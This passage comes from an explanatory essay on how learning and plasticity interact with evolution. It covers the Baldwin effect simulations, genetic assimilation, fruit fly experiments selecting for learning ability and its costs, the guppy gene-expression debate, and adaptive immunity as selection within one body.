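The 1987 simulation therefore showed more clearly that learning can guide evolution than that evolution then fixes what was learned. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, ran the same process until either every animal had all 20 right genes or that outcome had become impossible. The fully innate network took over in 16.7% of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations. They estimate it would have taken over in about one run in 10 million if learning had given no fitness benefit.

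Easier learning can make this last step less likely. With 20 genes, a limit of about 250 guesses gave the best chance of a fully innate network, because with 1,000 guesses an animal with open genes did almost as well as one without. Yet individuals with a higher limit tend to leave more offspring, so selection pushes the limit up even when that makes a fully innate network less likely. Thomas Morgan (2020) and his co-authors describe the general pattern: plasticity can make a useful trait appear sooner but delay its genetic fixation. (Some neural networks show the reverse tendency, when in-context learning appears early in training and later fades.)

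### Waddington's heat-shocked flies

The biologist Conrad Waddington showed that selection can make an environmentally triggered trait appear without its trigger. In an experiment he published in 1953, he exposed developing fruit flies to a heat shock. About 40% grew wings without a cross-vein, a short vein that links two longer ones. He bred from these flies and repeated the shock and selection in each generation. Eventually some flies lacked the vein without any heat shock. He called this genetic assimilation. In a similar experiment, he treated embryos with ether, which made some develop a second thorax. After about 20 generations of selection, some flies developed one without ether.

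The usual explanation is a threshold. Suppose many genes contribute to a score, and the vein fails to form when the score passes 10. In the original stock the scores run from 3 to 8, so every fly has the vein at normal temperatures. Heat adds 4 points, so the vein fails to form in any fly that scores above 6 before heating. The breeder can then identify the high-scoring flies and breed from them. This combines genes that were scattered among different flies, until some descendants score above 10 without heat.

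The biologists Theodosius Dobzhansky and Ernst Mayr argued that Waddington had only selected variants already present in his stock. When Fanti and colleagues repeated the work in 2017 and sequenced the flies' DNA, they traced the wing changes to new mutations, including some caused by mobile DNA that the heat had activated. Under both explanations, the flies passed on ordinary genetic differences, without Lamarck's mechanism.

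The experiments prove less about learning, because a missing vein is not a learned behaviour and gave the flies no known benefit, and Waddington chose which flies bred. Some evidence of assimilation in nature comes from tiger snakes, which have large heads on islands with large prey. In recently isolated populations, the large heads develop through plasticity, but in older ones they have become genetically built in. However, a 2023 analysis of gene activity found that assimilation is rare in adaptation to new environments.

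Learned behaviour may also be harder to assimilate than a wing vein. Downing, in *Computational Explorations of the Baldwin Effect*, finds this second phase hard to reconcile with control by a neural network. One likely difficulty is the genomic bottleneck. The genome has no separate gene for each connection, so a mutation cannot simply specify a learned connection. Hinton and Nowlan gave each connection its own gene for simplicity, but argue that learning would still make the search easier if each gene influenced many connections.

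### How much depends on an extreme problem?

In *Undermining the Baldwin expediting effect*, Ancel (2000) objects that the models in which plasticity speeds up evolution give high fitness to a single phenotype and treat all others as equally bad. On a smoother landscape, where partial success also raises fitness, selection can make progress without learning. *The Baldwin effect under multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (2012) cites an analysis in which plasticity slowed evolution on a smooth, bell-shaped fitness peak and sped it up on a sharper one.

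Hinton and Nowlan largely concede this point. They write that the effect is of little interest to biologists who believe that natural fitness landscapes have gentle slopes. It is hard to tell how often they do, because the animals whose evolution biologists would examine may already have been plastic.

Santos and colleagues showed that animals without learning can solve even the 1987 problem. Hinton and Nowlan had assumed that a perfect genome would not spread without learning, because mating would break it up. But a perfect animal has 20 times the normal chance of being chosen as a parent, and about one in 19 of its offspring with random partners is also perfect. It therefore has slightly more than one perfect offspring on average, and closer to two when the population is large. In simulations of 1,000 non-learners, the perfect genome took over in 14 of 100 runs within 150 generations.

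This need not contradict Fontanari and Santos's figure of one run in 10 million, because the two sets of non-learners began with different genes. Santos and colleagues started with no open genes, and each gene was equally likely to be right or wrong. Fontanari and Santos kept the open genes but made them useless, so each gene had only a one in four chance of being right. That lowers the chance that any one starting genome is perfect from about one in a million to about one in a trillion.

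In a larger set of runs with the coin-toss start, non-learners had a 17.2% chance of fixing the perfect genome, about the same as the learners' 16.7%, and needed only 174 generations on average. So the 1987 model doesn't show that learning is the quickest way to an innate skill, but it does show that learners can soon have a working network even if they never evolve a fully innate one, and that learning greatly improves the odds when the right genes are scarce.

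Hinton and Nowlan thought a guess could be almost as useful to evolution as producing a whole new animal. Santos and colleagues estimated that it was only about a tenth as useful in this problem. Guessing may still be worthwhile, since a guess usually takes far less time and energy than producing a new animal.

Houghton found that cooperation can guide evolution as learning does. In his simulation, four animals succeed together if, for each of the 20 properties, at least one of them has the right gene. The average number of right genes rose quickly to 16 and then much more slowly, because a group whose members have 16 each already succeeds 97% of the time. Cooperation and learning both help by giving an incomplete set of right genes some value, and both weaken selection for the remaining ones once success is nearly certain.

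### When learning hides genetic differences

Selection works on differences in fitness, and learning can shrink them. Giles Mayley named this the hiding effect. Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2009), in *The Influence of Learning on Evolution*, worked out a general rule for when learning speeds up evolution and when it slows it down. For each genotype x they calculate the gain from learning,

g(x) = fitness with learning / fitness without learning.

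If g rises towards the better genotypes, learning widens the proportional differences between animals and speeds up evolution. If g falls, learning has the opposite effects.

One of their examples is Daniel Papaj's model of insects adapting to a new host plant. Each insect inherits a response between 0 and 1, where 1 is ideal, and learning moves it towards 1 over 100 trials. Without learning, an insect born at 0.2 has a fitness of 0.36 and one born at 0.8 has a fitness of 0.96, so the second leaves 2.7 times as many offspring. With learning, their fitness values are about 0.98 and 0.999, so the second leaves less than 2% more offspring.

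In Hinton and Nowlan's model the gain runs the other way, at least initially. All imperfect genomes have a fitness of 1 without learning. With learning, a genome with ten open genes and no wrong ones has an expected fitness of 7.9, and one with five has 19.4. Learning reveals a difference that selection could not otherwise act on. (Experiments with real flies have found that learning can either speed up or slow down the evolution of an innate preference.)

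Paenke and colleagues' rule applies to a population climbing a single slope. It does not predict how long a population will take to cross from one peak to a higher one. The hiding effect might even help with such a crossing, because a population can leave the lower peak more easily if learning weakens selection for staying there.

Hiding and revealing can also occur at different times in the same lineage. When Paenke and colleagues simulated animals that learned better if they inherited a better starting point, learning sped up evolution at first, then slowed it as the population neared peak fitness. *Facilitation of evolution by plasticity scales with phenotypic complexity* argues that plasticity helps evolution more in more complex organisms, which fits the idea that learning matters most where many parts must work together before selection can reward any of them.

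### When the environment cycles

All these models have a stable target, so an innate solution would always be at least as good as a learned one. Bennati, Aguilar and Helbing (2017), in *How intelligence can change the course of evolution*, simulated foragers whose food supply alternated between two seasons. Each forager inherited an aptitude for collecting two foods, and being better at one meant being worse at the other. Foragers that could not learn split into two groups of specialists, while those that could learn evolved an intermediate aptitude that let them adjust quickly to either season.

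A simplified version of the researchers' formula shows why. Let a be the inherited aptitude for the first food, 1 − a the aptitude for the second, and d the distance that learning can move either skill. If the two foods are equally common over time and success depends on the square of skill, average success is

½ × (a + d)² + ½ × (1 − a + d)²,

where neither skill can exceed 1. Without learning (d = 0), a specialist with a = 1 scores 0.5 and a generalist with a = 0.5 scores only 0.25. If learning can move a skill by 0.5, the specialist scores 0.625 and the generalist scores 1, because it can become perfect at whichever food is available. A cost of learning that is the same for both leaves this ranking unchanged.

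The generalist's advantage depends on how fast the animals learn relative to the length of the seasons. If learning is slow or the seasons are short, d is small and specialists still do better. If d is well above 0.5, many aptitudes do equally well because learning makes up for the differences between them. At intermediate values of d, selection favours the starting point from which both foraging skills are easiest to learn, rather than either skill on its own.

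Machine learning researchers have used the same principle for meta-learning, in which a slow process that runs over many tasks shapes a fast one that adapts to each task. In *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, Fernando and colleagues (2018) evolved the initial weights of neural networks and settings that control how they learn. Each network trained on a task, such as fitting a new curve from a few points, and selection depended on how well it performed after training. Its offspring inherited its initial weights and settings, with mutations, but not the weights it had learned.

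The networks evolved to learn new tasks from little data. MAML, a method that calculates how changes in the initial weights would affect performance after learning, needed less data than evolution in simple cases. Evolution did not need to trace the effects of each change back through the learning process, so it could work with much longer periods of learning and with settings that MAML could not easily adjust.

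## What happened when fruit flies were bred in changing environments?

In a breeding experiment, the animals' biology determines how learning works and what its drawbacks are, whereas in a simulation the programmer decides both. The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* suits these experiments because it can go from egg to parent in two weeks. Females also lay their eggs over a long period, often on several fruits, and feed on the fruit they lay on. A female can therefore taste whether a fruit is good and, if it isn't, lay her later eggs elsewhere.

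Breeders had already tested rats and flies and let only the best learners reproduce, which produced animals that learned unusually well. Such artificial selection shows that learning ability is partly hereditary, but it cannot show whether learning is worth its drawbacks, because the best learners become parents regardless. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, instead created conditions in which learning ought to help, and bred each generation from the eggs the flies laid. A fly that learned well but laid few eggs would have no advantage. Mery's doctoral thesis, *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), describes this experiment and three that followed from it.

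### Orange one generation, pineapple the next

The flies came from a stock of about 2,000 collected in Basel. Mery divided them into eight experimental and eight control populations, each with 150 adults per generation. In every generation, each population spent nine hours in a dark cage with two dishes of jelly, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice. Fresh dishes replaced the old ones every three hours.

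For the first three hours, one of the dishes offered to the experimental flies also contained quinine, which is bitter. The flies laid fewer than 2% of their eggs on that dish. The later dishes contained no quinine, so only flies that remembered which flavour had been bitter had a reason to keep avoiding it. Mery bred the next generation from 250 eggs laid in the last three hours on the flavour that had not been bitter, which was orange in odd-numbered generations and pineapple in even-numbered ones. The control populations were bred from the same alternating flavours but never met quinine, so they could not tell which flavour the next generation would come from. All larvae grew up on the same cornmeal, so they could not acquire a taste for either fruit.

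The alternation made inherited preferences useless. Suppose a fly always lays a share x of her eggs on orange. Her share of eggs in the right place is x in one generation and 1 − x in the next, and the geometric mean of the two is

√(x × (1 − x)).

This is never more than 0.5, the value for a fly with no preference. To do better, a fly had to use the day's experience or lay more eggs on both flavours.

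At the start of the experiment, the quinine had no detectable effect on where the flies later laid their eggs. From about generation 15, the experimental flies consistently laid a larger share of their eggs on the correct flavour than the controls did during the middle three hours. From generation 17, they also did so during the last three. Egg numbers did not rise, and innate preference did not change. When Mery tested flies without quinine, the experimental and control populations both laid close to 58% of their eggs on orange, the same share as their ancestors.

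Mery estimates that learning gave the experimental flies a 15% advantage in geometric mean fitness by generation 23. The controls' preference gives a geometric mean of √(0.58 × 0.42), or 0.494. A population that scored 65% on orange when orange was right and 50% on pineapple when pineapple was right would have a geometric mean of 0.570, about 15% higher. So the advantage does not require very strong learning. The estimate assumes that the two kinds of fly were equal in every other respect, which later tests contradicted.

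### Faster learning, longer memory, the same ceiling

To find out what had evolved, Mery shut flies in vials with orange or pineapple jelly made bitter with quinine for sessions of 45 minutes, then gave them a choice of the two flavours without quinine. The experimental flies changed where they laid their eggs after one session. The controls needed three sessions to learn to avoid pineapple and five to learn to avoid orange. After seven sessions, the two groups avoided the flavour that had been bitter equally strongly.

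The two groups also forgot at different rates. They responded about equally when tested immediately after five sessions. Mery could detect no effect in the controls after two hours, but the experimental flies still showed one after three hours.

Both groups reached the same maximum level of avoidance, which helps to rule out the possibility that the experimental flies had simply evolved a greater dislike of quinine. If they had, quinine would have been a stronger punishment and should have produced stronger avoidance however long the training lasted. A keener sense of smell is also unlikely, since both groups responded in the same way to fruit juice diluted up to 256 times.

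The control flies eventually succeeded too, so selection had improved an ability the flies already had. Like Kozielska and Weissing's simulations, the experiment therefore shows little about how learning begins.

### The test with apple and tomato

At generation 43, Mery repeated the egg-laying test with apple and tomato jelly, which none of the populations had encountered during the experiment. The experimental flies again avoided the flavour that had been bitter, and the controls again showed no response. Without quinine, both groups laid about 72% of their eggs on tomato. The response that the experimental flies had evolved was therefore not limited to orange and pineapple.

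But the test changed only the flavours. The flies still chose between two fruit jellies to lay their eggs on, quinine still marked the worse one, and the time between training and testing was the same. Apple was not new to the lineage, because the researchers had baited their traps in Basel with apple and peach. The test also did not measure survival or reproduction in a new habitat, or show what the flies would do if bitterness began to mark the better site.

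Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, describes a later test in which researchers blew an odour through a tube of flies while shaking them violently, then blew through a second odour without shaking. The flies then chose between the two odours in a T-shaped maze. Flies from the selected populations avoided the odour paired with shaking more than the controls did, and after repeated training they still remembered it better 24 hours later. This task involves no fruit, quinine or egg-laying. It also requires a different kind of learning, because a fly is shaken whatever it does, whereas in the cage it tastes quinine only if it visits the wrong dish. The selected flies also learned better when they were rewarded with sugar, according to unpublished data that Mery mentions.

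When Kawecki and a colleague bred flies directly for avoiding an odour paired with shaking, the flies did not improve, even though selection on egg-laying had improved the same sort of performance as a by-product. Whether learning evolves may therefore depend on how selection is applied and on the genetic variants a stock happens to contain, as well as on how useful learning would be.

### What better learning cost the flies

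If flies can evolve to learn so much better in about 20 generations, it is puzzling that wild flies have not done so already. Kawecki suggests that the benefits of better learning are too small to make up for its drawbacks, and several experiments have found drawbacks.

In nature, many larvae often share a small patch of fruit. At generation 37, Mery put ten eggs from a selected or control population into a vial with ten eggs of a white-eyed laboratory strain, and counted how many of each survived to adulthood. With 125 milligrams of yeast, about 70% of larvae survived and the selected populations competed as well as the controls. With 50 or 25 milligrams, the selected populations competed significantly worse than the controls. At 25 milligrams they made up about half of the survivors, so they did no better than the white-eyed strain, which Mery expected to be a poor competitor because of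 its mutation.

These larvae had not had to learn anything, so the handicap seems to come with the learning ability itself, whether or not a fly uses it. Mery rules out inbreeding in small populations as the cause, because crosses between different selected populations competed just as poorly. He suspects that the larvae diverted resources to their nervous systems, but he did not test this.

*An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery and Kawecki, 2004) reports that using learning also reduced egg production in the selected flies. For 24 days, flies from five selected and five control populations had to learn to avoid pineapple one day and orange the next. Other flies from the same populations were kept in the same way but were not exposed to quinine. Egg production fell with age in every group, but among the selected flies it fell faster in those that had to learn every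 day. Daily quinine made no such difference in the control populations, so the chemical alone does not explain the faster decline.

Egg production dropped sharply in two of the five selected populations, compared with their untrained relatives. Two others kept up their egg production but learned less well by the end, and the fifth showed no clear decline in either. Over the last six days, egg production had fallen most in the populations that still learned best, with a correlation of −0.93 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). The correlation over the first six days was only −0.38, which could easily be chance. Five populations are very few for a correlation, but the pattern counts against the rival explanation that old memories were interfering with new ones, because the flies should then have both learned badly and laid few eggs.

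Selection for learning also shortened the flies' lives. *Learning ability and longevity (2008)* describes this as the strongest side effect the researchers measured. They then tested the reverse effect in flies selected for long life. When young, these flies learned almost 40% less well than ordinary flies, but the difference disappeared with age.

Mery's breeding regime selected only weakly against some of these drawbacks. The larvae had plenty of food, and the adults bred two weeks after they were laid as eggs, so poor competitors and short-lived flies were at little disadvantage. The estimated 15% advantage does not include either drawback. In an orchard, where larvae go hungry and an adult may need to survive for weeks to find good fruit, the balance of benefits and drawbacks could be quite different.

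### Learning evolved where the answer never changed

Mery expected that a constant environment would produce a fixed preference and no improvement in learning. He tested this with four more breeding regimes, each with eight populations. Orange was always the right flavour in two regimes, and pineapple in the other two. In one regime of each pair, the flies never encountered quinine, so only an innate preference could help. In the other, quinine marked the wrong flavour for the first three hours, so learning could also help.

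Learning evolved in both regimes that had quinine, appearing by generation 23 in the flies selected for pineapple and by generation 46 in those selected for orange. Flies in the regimes without quinine showed no improvement.

This only seems to contradict the rule that stable conditions favour a fixed response, because the rule applies only when a good fixed response is available, and these flies had none. They at first laid only 42% of their eggs on pineapple. After 23 generations of selection without quinine this had risen to 47%, and the populations that survived to generation 46 no longer differed detectably from the controls. In the payoff model used earlier, an animal with such a preference is wrong more than half the time even though its environment never changes. Daniel Papaj, whose model had predicted that learning would evolve under these conditions, expected the advantage of learning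 to fade once innate preference became nearly perfect. Mery's flies were still far from that point after almost 50 generations, and he suggests they might never reach it.

Learning also changed how fast the innate preference evolved. To measure this, Mery tested flies from all four regimes with no quinine present. When pineapple was the right flavour, populations that could learn evolved a stronger innate preference for it, laying about 55% of their eggs on pineapple, compared with 47% for populations that could not learn. When orange was right, learning slowed the evolution of the preference. Populations that could not learn went from laying 58% of their eggs on orange to 72% in 23 generations, and those that could learn lagged behind, though this difference was no longer statistically significant by generation 46. Paenke and colleagues' rule allows for both effects.

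Mery suggests that the flies' initial preferences explain the result. Experience should change behaviour most in flies without a firm preference, because a fly strongly drawn to orange needs many bad experiences there and seldom discovers that pineapple is better. For example, two flies might lay 40% and 50% of their eggs on pineapple without training. If experience with bitter orange raises these to 45% and 65%, learning has doubled the difference between the flies, which gives selection more variation to act on. Among flies that already lean towards the right flavour, learning shrinks the differences instead (the hiding effect).

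This explanation is tentative. A 58% preference for orange is weak, and the explanation doesn't account for why innate preference for pineapple barely evolved without learning. Mery mentions another possibility that could account for this too. Female fruit flies prefer to lay eggs where others have laid. A rare fly that preferred pineapple might therefore have followed the others to orange, until bitter orange drove them all to pineapple.

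Mery and Kawecki later published the experiment in *The effect of learning on experimental evolution of resource preference in Drosophila*, with the same conclusion that learning helped one preference evolve and hindered the other. The flies selected for pineapple had learned to avoid bitter orange in every generation, yet in the tests they responded much more strongly to bitter pineapple, and this result remains unexplained. The populations whose correct flavour alternated did not show this imbalance. Learning could therefore evolve without change, but alternating the correct flavour may have helped produce flies that learned equally well in either direction.

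### A model with two kinds of change

Mery's alternating environment changed between generations, but within each generation the quinine was an honest guide. Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens, who had worked out in 1991 why the timing of change matters, separated these two features. Their model concerns an animal that must choose between two actions, and it can be stated with two probabilities:

- f, the fixity of the best action, is how often the same action is best across generations. An animal with the right inherited preference chooses correctly with this probability.
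- r, the reliability of experience, is how often the action that experience recommends really is the best one. An animal that follows its experience chooses correctly with this probability.

If a right choice is worth 1 and learning costs c per choice, learning wins when

r − f > c.

When r = 0.9 and f = 0.6, learning does better than following an inherited preference unless it lowers the payoff by more than 0.3. If r were 0.6 and f were 0.9, an animal that trusted its experience would be wrong four times in ten, while its inherited preference would be wrong only once in ten. The two probabilities play the same roles as p and q in the earlier payoff model, so change between generations lowers f, and change within a lifetime can lower r.

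A breeder can set both probabilities by choosing which eggs to keep. Always keeping the eggs laid on orange makes f equal to 1. If the breeder keeps eggs from the previously bitter flavour in some generations, the quinine becomes misleading and r falls. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, bred flies for 30 generations under different combinations of f and r. According to Dunlap's doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), learning evolved under some combinations and non-learning under others, and the result depended on how the two probabilities interacted, as the model predicts.

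The model does not account for what happened in Mery's constant environments. There f and r were both 1, so learning should have had no advantage, and even a slight drawback should have ruled it out. The model fails here because f is the accuracy that a perfectly adapted preference would have, and does not show whether the population has such a preference or how many generations it would need to evolve one. The model therefore predicts the end result of evolution better than the stages before it.

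### Flies prepared to learn one thing rather than another

Many animals learn some associations far more easily than others, which psychologists call prepared learning. In the best-known case, the Garcia effect, rats quickly learn to avoid food that made them ill, but not lights or sounds paired with illness. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* gives the usual explanation, that in nature food is far more likely to cause illness than anything a rat sees or hears. This is plausible, but we can't observe how the bias evolved in rats.

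In a study published in 2014, Dunlap and Stephens tried to produce such a bias in flies by applying the same model to two kinds of experience at once. Egg-laying sites now differed in both colour and odour, and the researchers separately varied how reliably each cue, when paired with quinine, indicated the site to avoid. Dunlap describes the reliability of the link between a stimulus, an action and its consequence as the model's key variable in a report by her university, UMSL (2014).

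Learning from an unreliable cue can leave a fly worse off than ignoring it. Suppose that what a fly learns about odour is right 90% of the time, and what it learns about colour is right 50% of the time, independently of odour. When the two point to different sites, odour is right nine times out of ten. A fly that gave them equal weight would lose much of the benefit of learning about odour. Selection should therefore improve learning about odour and weaken learning about colour.

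After 40 generations, populations from environments where only odour was reliable had become better at learning about odour and worse at learning about colour. Flies from environments where only colour was reliable learned better about colour than about odour.

At first sight this conflicts with the tests on Mery's flies, whose improvement carried over from fruit and quinine to odours and shaking. The selection regimes probably explain the difference. Mery's flies had one lesson to learn, and it was always true, so nothing penalised a general improvement in learning. Dunlap and Stephens added a second source of lessons that could be misleading, and a fly that learned from everything would have suffered for it. Even in Dunlap's laboratory, improvement sometimes carried over. Iturralde (2018), in *Transcriptomics of learning*, found that flies from populations selected for learning where to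 lay eggs also learned better in a T-shaped maze. (He also found signs that these flies had given up some immune defence.)

Comparisons between species suggest that evolution in nature can be equally selective. Burns and Saltz (2024), in *Species differences in learning about gustatory and visual stimuli*, tested two closely related fruit flies that separated at most about 400,000 years ago. *Drosophila simulans* eats many kinds of fruit, while *Drosophila sechellia* lives almost entirely on noni, which is toxic to most other flies. After exposure to quinine, *sechellia* avoided the food that had contained it but moved towards a visual pattern that had been paired with it. *Simulans* showed no learning in either test, but other researchers have found that it can learn to avoid an odour paired with an electric shock, so how well a species learns apparently depends on the task.

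### One species, small populations, similar tasks

Nearly all the selection experiments used *Drosophila melanogaster*, and most used quinine and a choice of where to lay eggs. Kawecki cites one quite different case, in which male flies learn to recognise females that will not mate. After 21 generations, males were better at this in populations where the sexes spent two weeks together each generation than in populations where they spent only 18 hours together. All these tasks require a fly to associate a cue with a good or bad result, so the experiments don't test whether similar conditions would favour learning a sequence of actions, a map or another animal's technique.

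The populations were also small enough for accidents to affect the results. At generation 27, insecticide got into Mery's laboratory. It wiped out one experimental and one control population in the alternating experiment, and 14 of the 39 populations in the constant one. One surviving population fell to about 20 adults. Mery suspended selection for five generations while numbers recovered. During this break the experimental flies lost part of their advantage, and they regained it only slowly, probably because useful genetic variants had disappeared.

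Different populations may also have evolved the same behaviour through different genetic changes. When Mery crossed selected populations, the offspring learned about 40% less well than the parental populations had in separate tests. Kawecki and Mery (2006) examined such crosses to find out how repeatable this evolution was. Their title, *Genetically idiosyncratic responses of Drosophila melanogaster populations to selection for improved learning*, indicates that each population responded in its own way. A drawback measured in one set of populations may therefore come from the genes that happened to spread there, and populations that evolved better learning through other genes might have a different drawback.

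Life in a cage also leaves out most of what a wild fly has to do. *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions* partly answers this objection. The researchers gave flies 15 hours with apple and orange jelly, one of them bitter, then released them in a greenhouse with traps baited with one fruit or the other. The flies' experience affected which traps they entered, so learning influences their choices even when they are not confined with two dishes. The experiment does not show that wild flies with better learning leave more offspring.

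Another fruit fly species succeeded in a new region without becoming better at learning. *Introduced Drosophila subobscura populations perform better than native populations* compared flies from the species' native range in Europe with flies from Chile, where people had accidentally introduced it. In a similar test with banana and strawberry odours, the introduced flies laid more eggs on the correct medium, but only because they laid more eggs altogether. Mery's flies could also have evolved to lay more eggs altogether, but they did not.

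Answering some of these questions will require new populations. Dunlap's laboratory lost its evolved flies when it shut during the pandemic, and its researchers are still working through the data they had collected, according to the laboratory's page *experimental evolution of cognition* (Cognition on the Wing).

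## Does plasticity help animals in environments their ancestors never met?

The fruit fly experiments tested only mild novelty, since the flies avoided bitter apple or tomato jelly much as they avoided the orange and pineapple they had evolved with. Human activity exposes wild animals to much larger changes. A predator may now find poisonous toads from another continent in its territory, and a seabird may find floating plastic that smells like food.

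Biologists call it plastic rescue when individuals adjust to a new environment well enough to keep their population going. Snell-Rood, Kobiela and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanisms of Plastic Rescue in Novel Environments*, argue that the chances of rescue depend on the kind of plasticity. Inherited switches that trigger a fixed response to a cue often produce the wrong response in a new environment. General bodily defences against heat, toxins or disease are more likely to help. The most promising mechanisms try out variants within one body and keep those that work, as trial-and-error learning and acquired immunity do.

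### Old rules in new surroundings

An inherited response to a cue fails when the cue no longer predicts the same outcome. Seabirds, for example, find food by the smell of dimethyl sulfide, which plastic in the ocean also gives off. According to *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019), many seabird species are therefore prone to mistake plastic for food. In an evolutionary trap like this one, a response that helped an animal's ancestors now harms it. Animals can also make the opposite mistake and avoid a safe habitat or a nutritious new food.

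An animal's ancestry also affects which cues it ignores. Some species time their breeding by day length, because a mild winter was never a reliable sign of an early spring. Day length on a given date stays the same as the climate warms, so these animals get no signal to breed earlier even if spring comes sooner. Animals that evolved on islands without predators often ignore signs of danger.

Old rules can still work if the new situation is similar enough to an old one. Australian bush rats defend themselves more strongly against an unfamiliar predator if it is closely related to one they know. A rule may also cover more cases if its cue is general. Water fleas respond to the chemicals of particular predators, but *Plasticity via feedback reduces the cost of developmental instability* notes that they also respond to chemicals from crushed water fleas. Any predator that crushes its prey would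 release these, including one the lineage had never met, though a crest might not protect against that predator.

### Guppies in safer streams

In *Non-adaptive plasticity potentiates rapid adaptive evolution of gene expression in nature*, Ghalambor, Hoke and colleagues (2015) used guppies in Trinidad to test whether inherited plastic responses tend to change animals in ways that help them. They took guppies from a stream where pike cichlids, a larger fish, preyed on them, and released 38 pregnant females and 38 males into each of two streams without cichlids. A year later, after three or four generations, they caught some of the descendants. They bred these and the original stock in the laboratory for two generations, so that any remaining differences between the stocks would be hereditary. They then split each family of newborns between tanks that shared their water with a cichlid and tanks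 that did not.

For each gene, the researchers could then measure plasticity by comparing its activity in siblings from the original stock reared with and without the smell of predators. They could measure how the gene's activity had evolved by comparing fish from the original and transplanted stocks, all reared without that smell.

The researchers measured 37,493 gene transcripts (the RNA copies of active genes) in the brains of adult males. They found 135 whose levels had evolved in the same direction in both new streams and in a population that had long lived without cichlids. For 120 of these (89%), the plastic change was in the opposite direction to the evolved change. Ghalambor and colleagues conclude that unhelpful plasticity speeds up evolution because it strengthens selection by moving a population further from what the new environment requires. Ghalambor told Science News that animals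 do not have to evolve where the environment already affects them in a helpful way.

Critics have questioned both the statistics and the interpretation. Mallard, Jakšić and Schlötterer (2018), in *Contesting the evidence for non-adaptive plasticity*, point out that a gene's measured activity in original fish reared without predators is used to calculate both its change when predators disappear and its change during evolution. Suppose the gene's true activity is 10 in every group, but by chance the researchers measure 12 in that group. The gene then seems to rise by 2 when predators disappear and to fall by 2 during evolution, although neither change happened. Simulations with no real differences between populations produced the same negative relationship.

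But chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole result. Ghalambor and colleagues had repeated their analysis on 250 datasets with shuffled population labels, which typically yielded about 6 qualifying transcripts, compared with 135 in the real data. The negative relationship between plasticity and evolution was also stronger in the real data than in any shuffled dataset. Mallard and his co-authors accept that the guppies may have evolved, but their simulations of small random differences between populations also produced extra qualifying transcripts and the negative relationship.

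Van Gestel and Weissing (2018), in *Is plasticity caused by single genes?*, object that 135 transcripts are not 135 independent pieces of evidence, because one hormone can affect many genes. In their model, the activity of a gene is

G = B + w × H + noise,

where B is its baseline activity, H is the level of the hormone and w is how strongly the gene responds to it. They set H at 0 when predators are present. Without predators, H rises to 1.6 in the original fish and 1.3 in their descendants. If w is 1, the gene's plastic change is +1.6 and its evolved change is 1.3 − 1.6 = −0.3. Apart from noise, the two changes have opposite signs whatever the value of w, and 87% of the 500 simulated genes showed the opposite-direction pattern. A slight drop in a single hormone, which might itself be due to chance, could therefore look like hundreds of separate mistakes.

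The model also shows that a response can count as "non-adaptive" when it has only gone a little too far. If the best hormone level without predators were 1.3, a rise from 0 to 1.6 would bring the fish much closer to it. But some of the evolved changes in the real guppies were larger than any of the plastic ones, so overshooting can't be the whole explanation. (Ghalambor and colleagues published a reply to both critiques in the same issue of *Nature*.)

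Similar patterns appear in other animals. In fruit flies on a specialised diet, over 90% of 108 genes changed in one direction during brief exposure and in the opposite direction during evolution, according to *Advancing behavioural genomics by considering timescale*. *Weak gene–gene interaction facilitates the evolution of gene expression plasticity* reports that when researchers moved rufous-capped babblers, a mountain songbird, between high and low altitudes, the birds' plastic responses also mostly went in the opposite direction to adaptation.

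But gene activity is only indirect evidence of how well an animal copes. *Adaptive phenotypic plasticity contributes to divergence between lake and river populations* describes an experiment that directly compared the performance of lake and river populations of an East African fish. Young fish from river parents, raised in ponds of lake water, did as well as those from lake parents. Earlier work had found that their body shape also shifted partway towards that of lake fish. So inherited plasticity sometimes helps in a new place, but the gene studies are a reason not to assume that it usually will.

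### Antibodies for substances that never existed before

The adaptive immune system can respond to a threat that is new to the lineage. In the 1890s Paul Ehrlich proposed that mammals are born with an antibody for every possible invader, specified in their genes. Karl Landsteiner later showed that animals also produce antibodies against newly made artificial substances. No ancestor could have encountered these substances, and a finite genome could not contain a separate antibody design for every substance chemists might invent.

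Linus Pauling and others suggested that the invader itself physically shapes the antibody. *Evolution Within the Body* explains that this idea failed because it could not account for why antibody production accelerates during an infection, why later antibodies bind better than earlier ones, or how the body remembers past invaders. In the 1950s Niels Jerne proposed that the body already has a varied stock of antibodies and that the invader only selects among them. Frank Macfarlane Burnet developed this into the theory of clonal selection.

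The process resembles evolution inside one body. Immune cells recombine and mutate their antibody genes at random, so different cells produce antibodies of different shapes. If an antibody binds to an invader, the cell that made it multiplies. Some of its descendants carry new mutations, and the cells whose antibodies bind best multiply most.

A large enough stock of different antibodies is likely to include some that bind to a new substance, because the fit does not have to be exact. Suppose a random antibody has a one in 100,000 chance of binding to a particular substance. A body with a million different antibodies would have about ten that bind to it, even if the substance had never existed before. A cell that makes one of these antibodies and divides twice a day would have more than 16,000 descendants within a week.

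Trial-and-error learning has the same structure, with actions in place of antibodies and reward in place of binding. Both can find a response that no ancestor used, but both depend on an inherited test of success, which can be wrong. For example, binding doesn't show that a substance is dangerous, and in hay fever the immune system produces antibodies against harmless pollen.

Snell-Rood and colleagues list delayed reproduction, greater investment in each individual and lower fecundity among the drawbacks of such mechanisms. A rapidly shrinking population may therefore die out before its members learn enough to save it, even if each could eventually have found the right response.

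### Which traps can an animal learn to escape?

Almost all animals can learn, yet many stay in evolutionary traps. An animal can escape through its own experience only if it survives its mistake, connects the bad result with what it did, and faces the same choice again.

Some traps give an animal no chance to learn from its mistake. A predator that eats a large cane toad may die of the poison, and an insect that lays all its eggs on an unsuitable foreign plant cannot choose a better one next time. In other cases the animal never learns the outcome. Many frogs leave a pond after laying their eggs, so a female does not find out if the pond dries up early and her tadpoles die, and she may use the same pond the following year. An approaching train can arrive too soon after the first warning for an animal to react.

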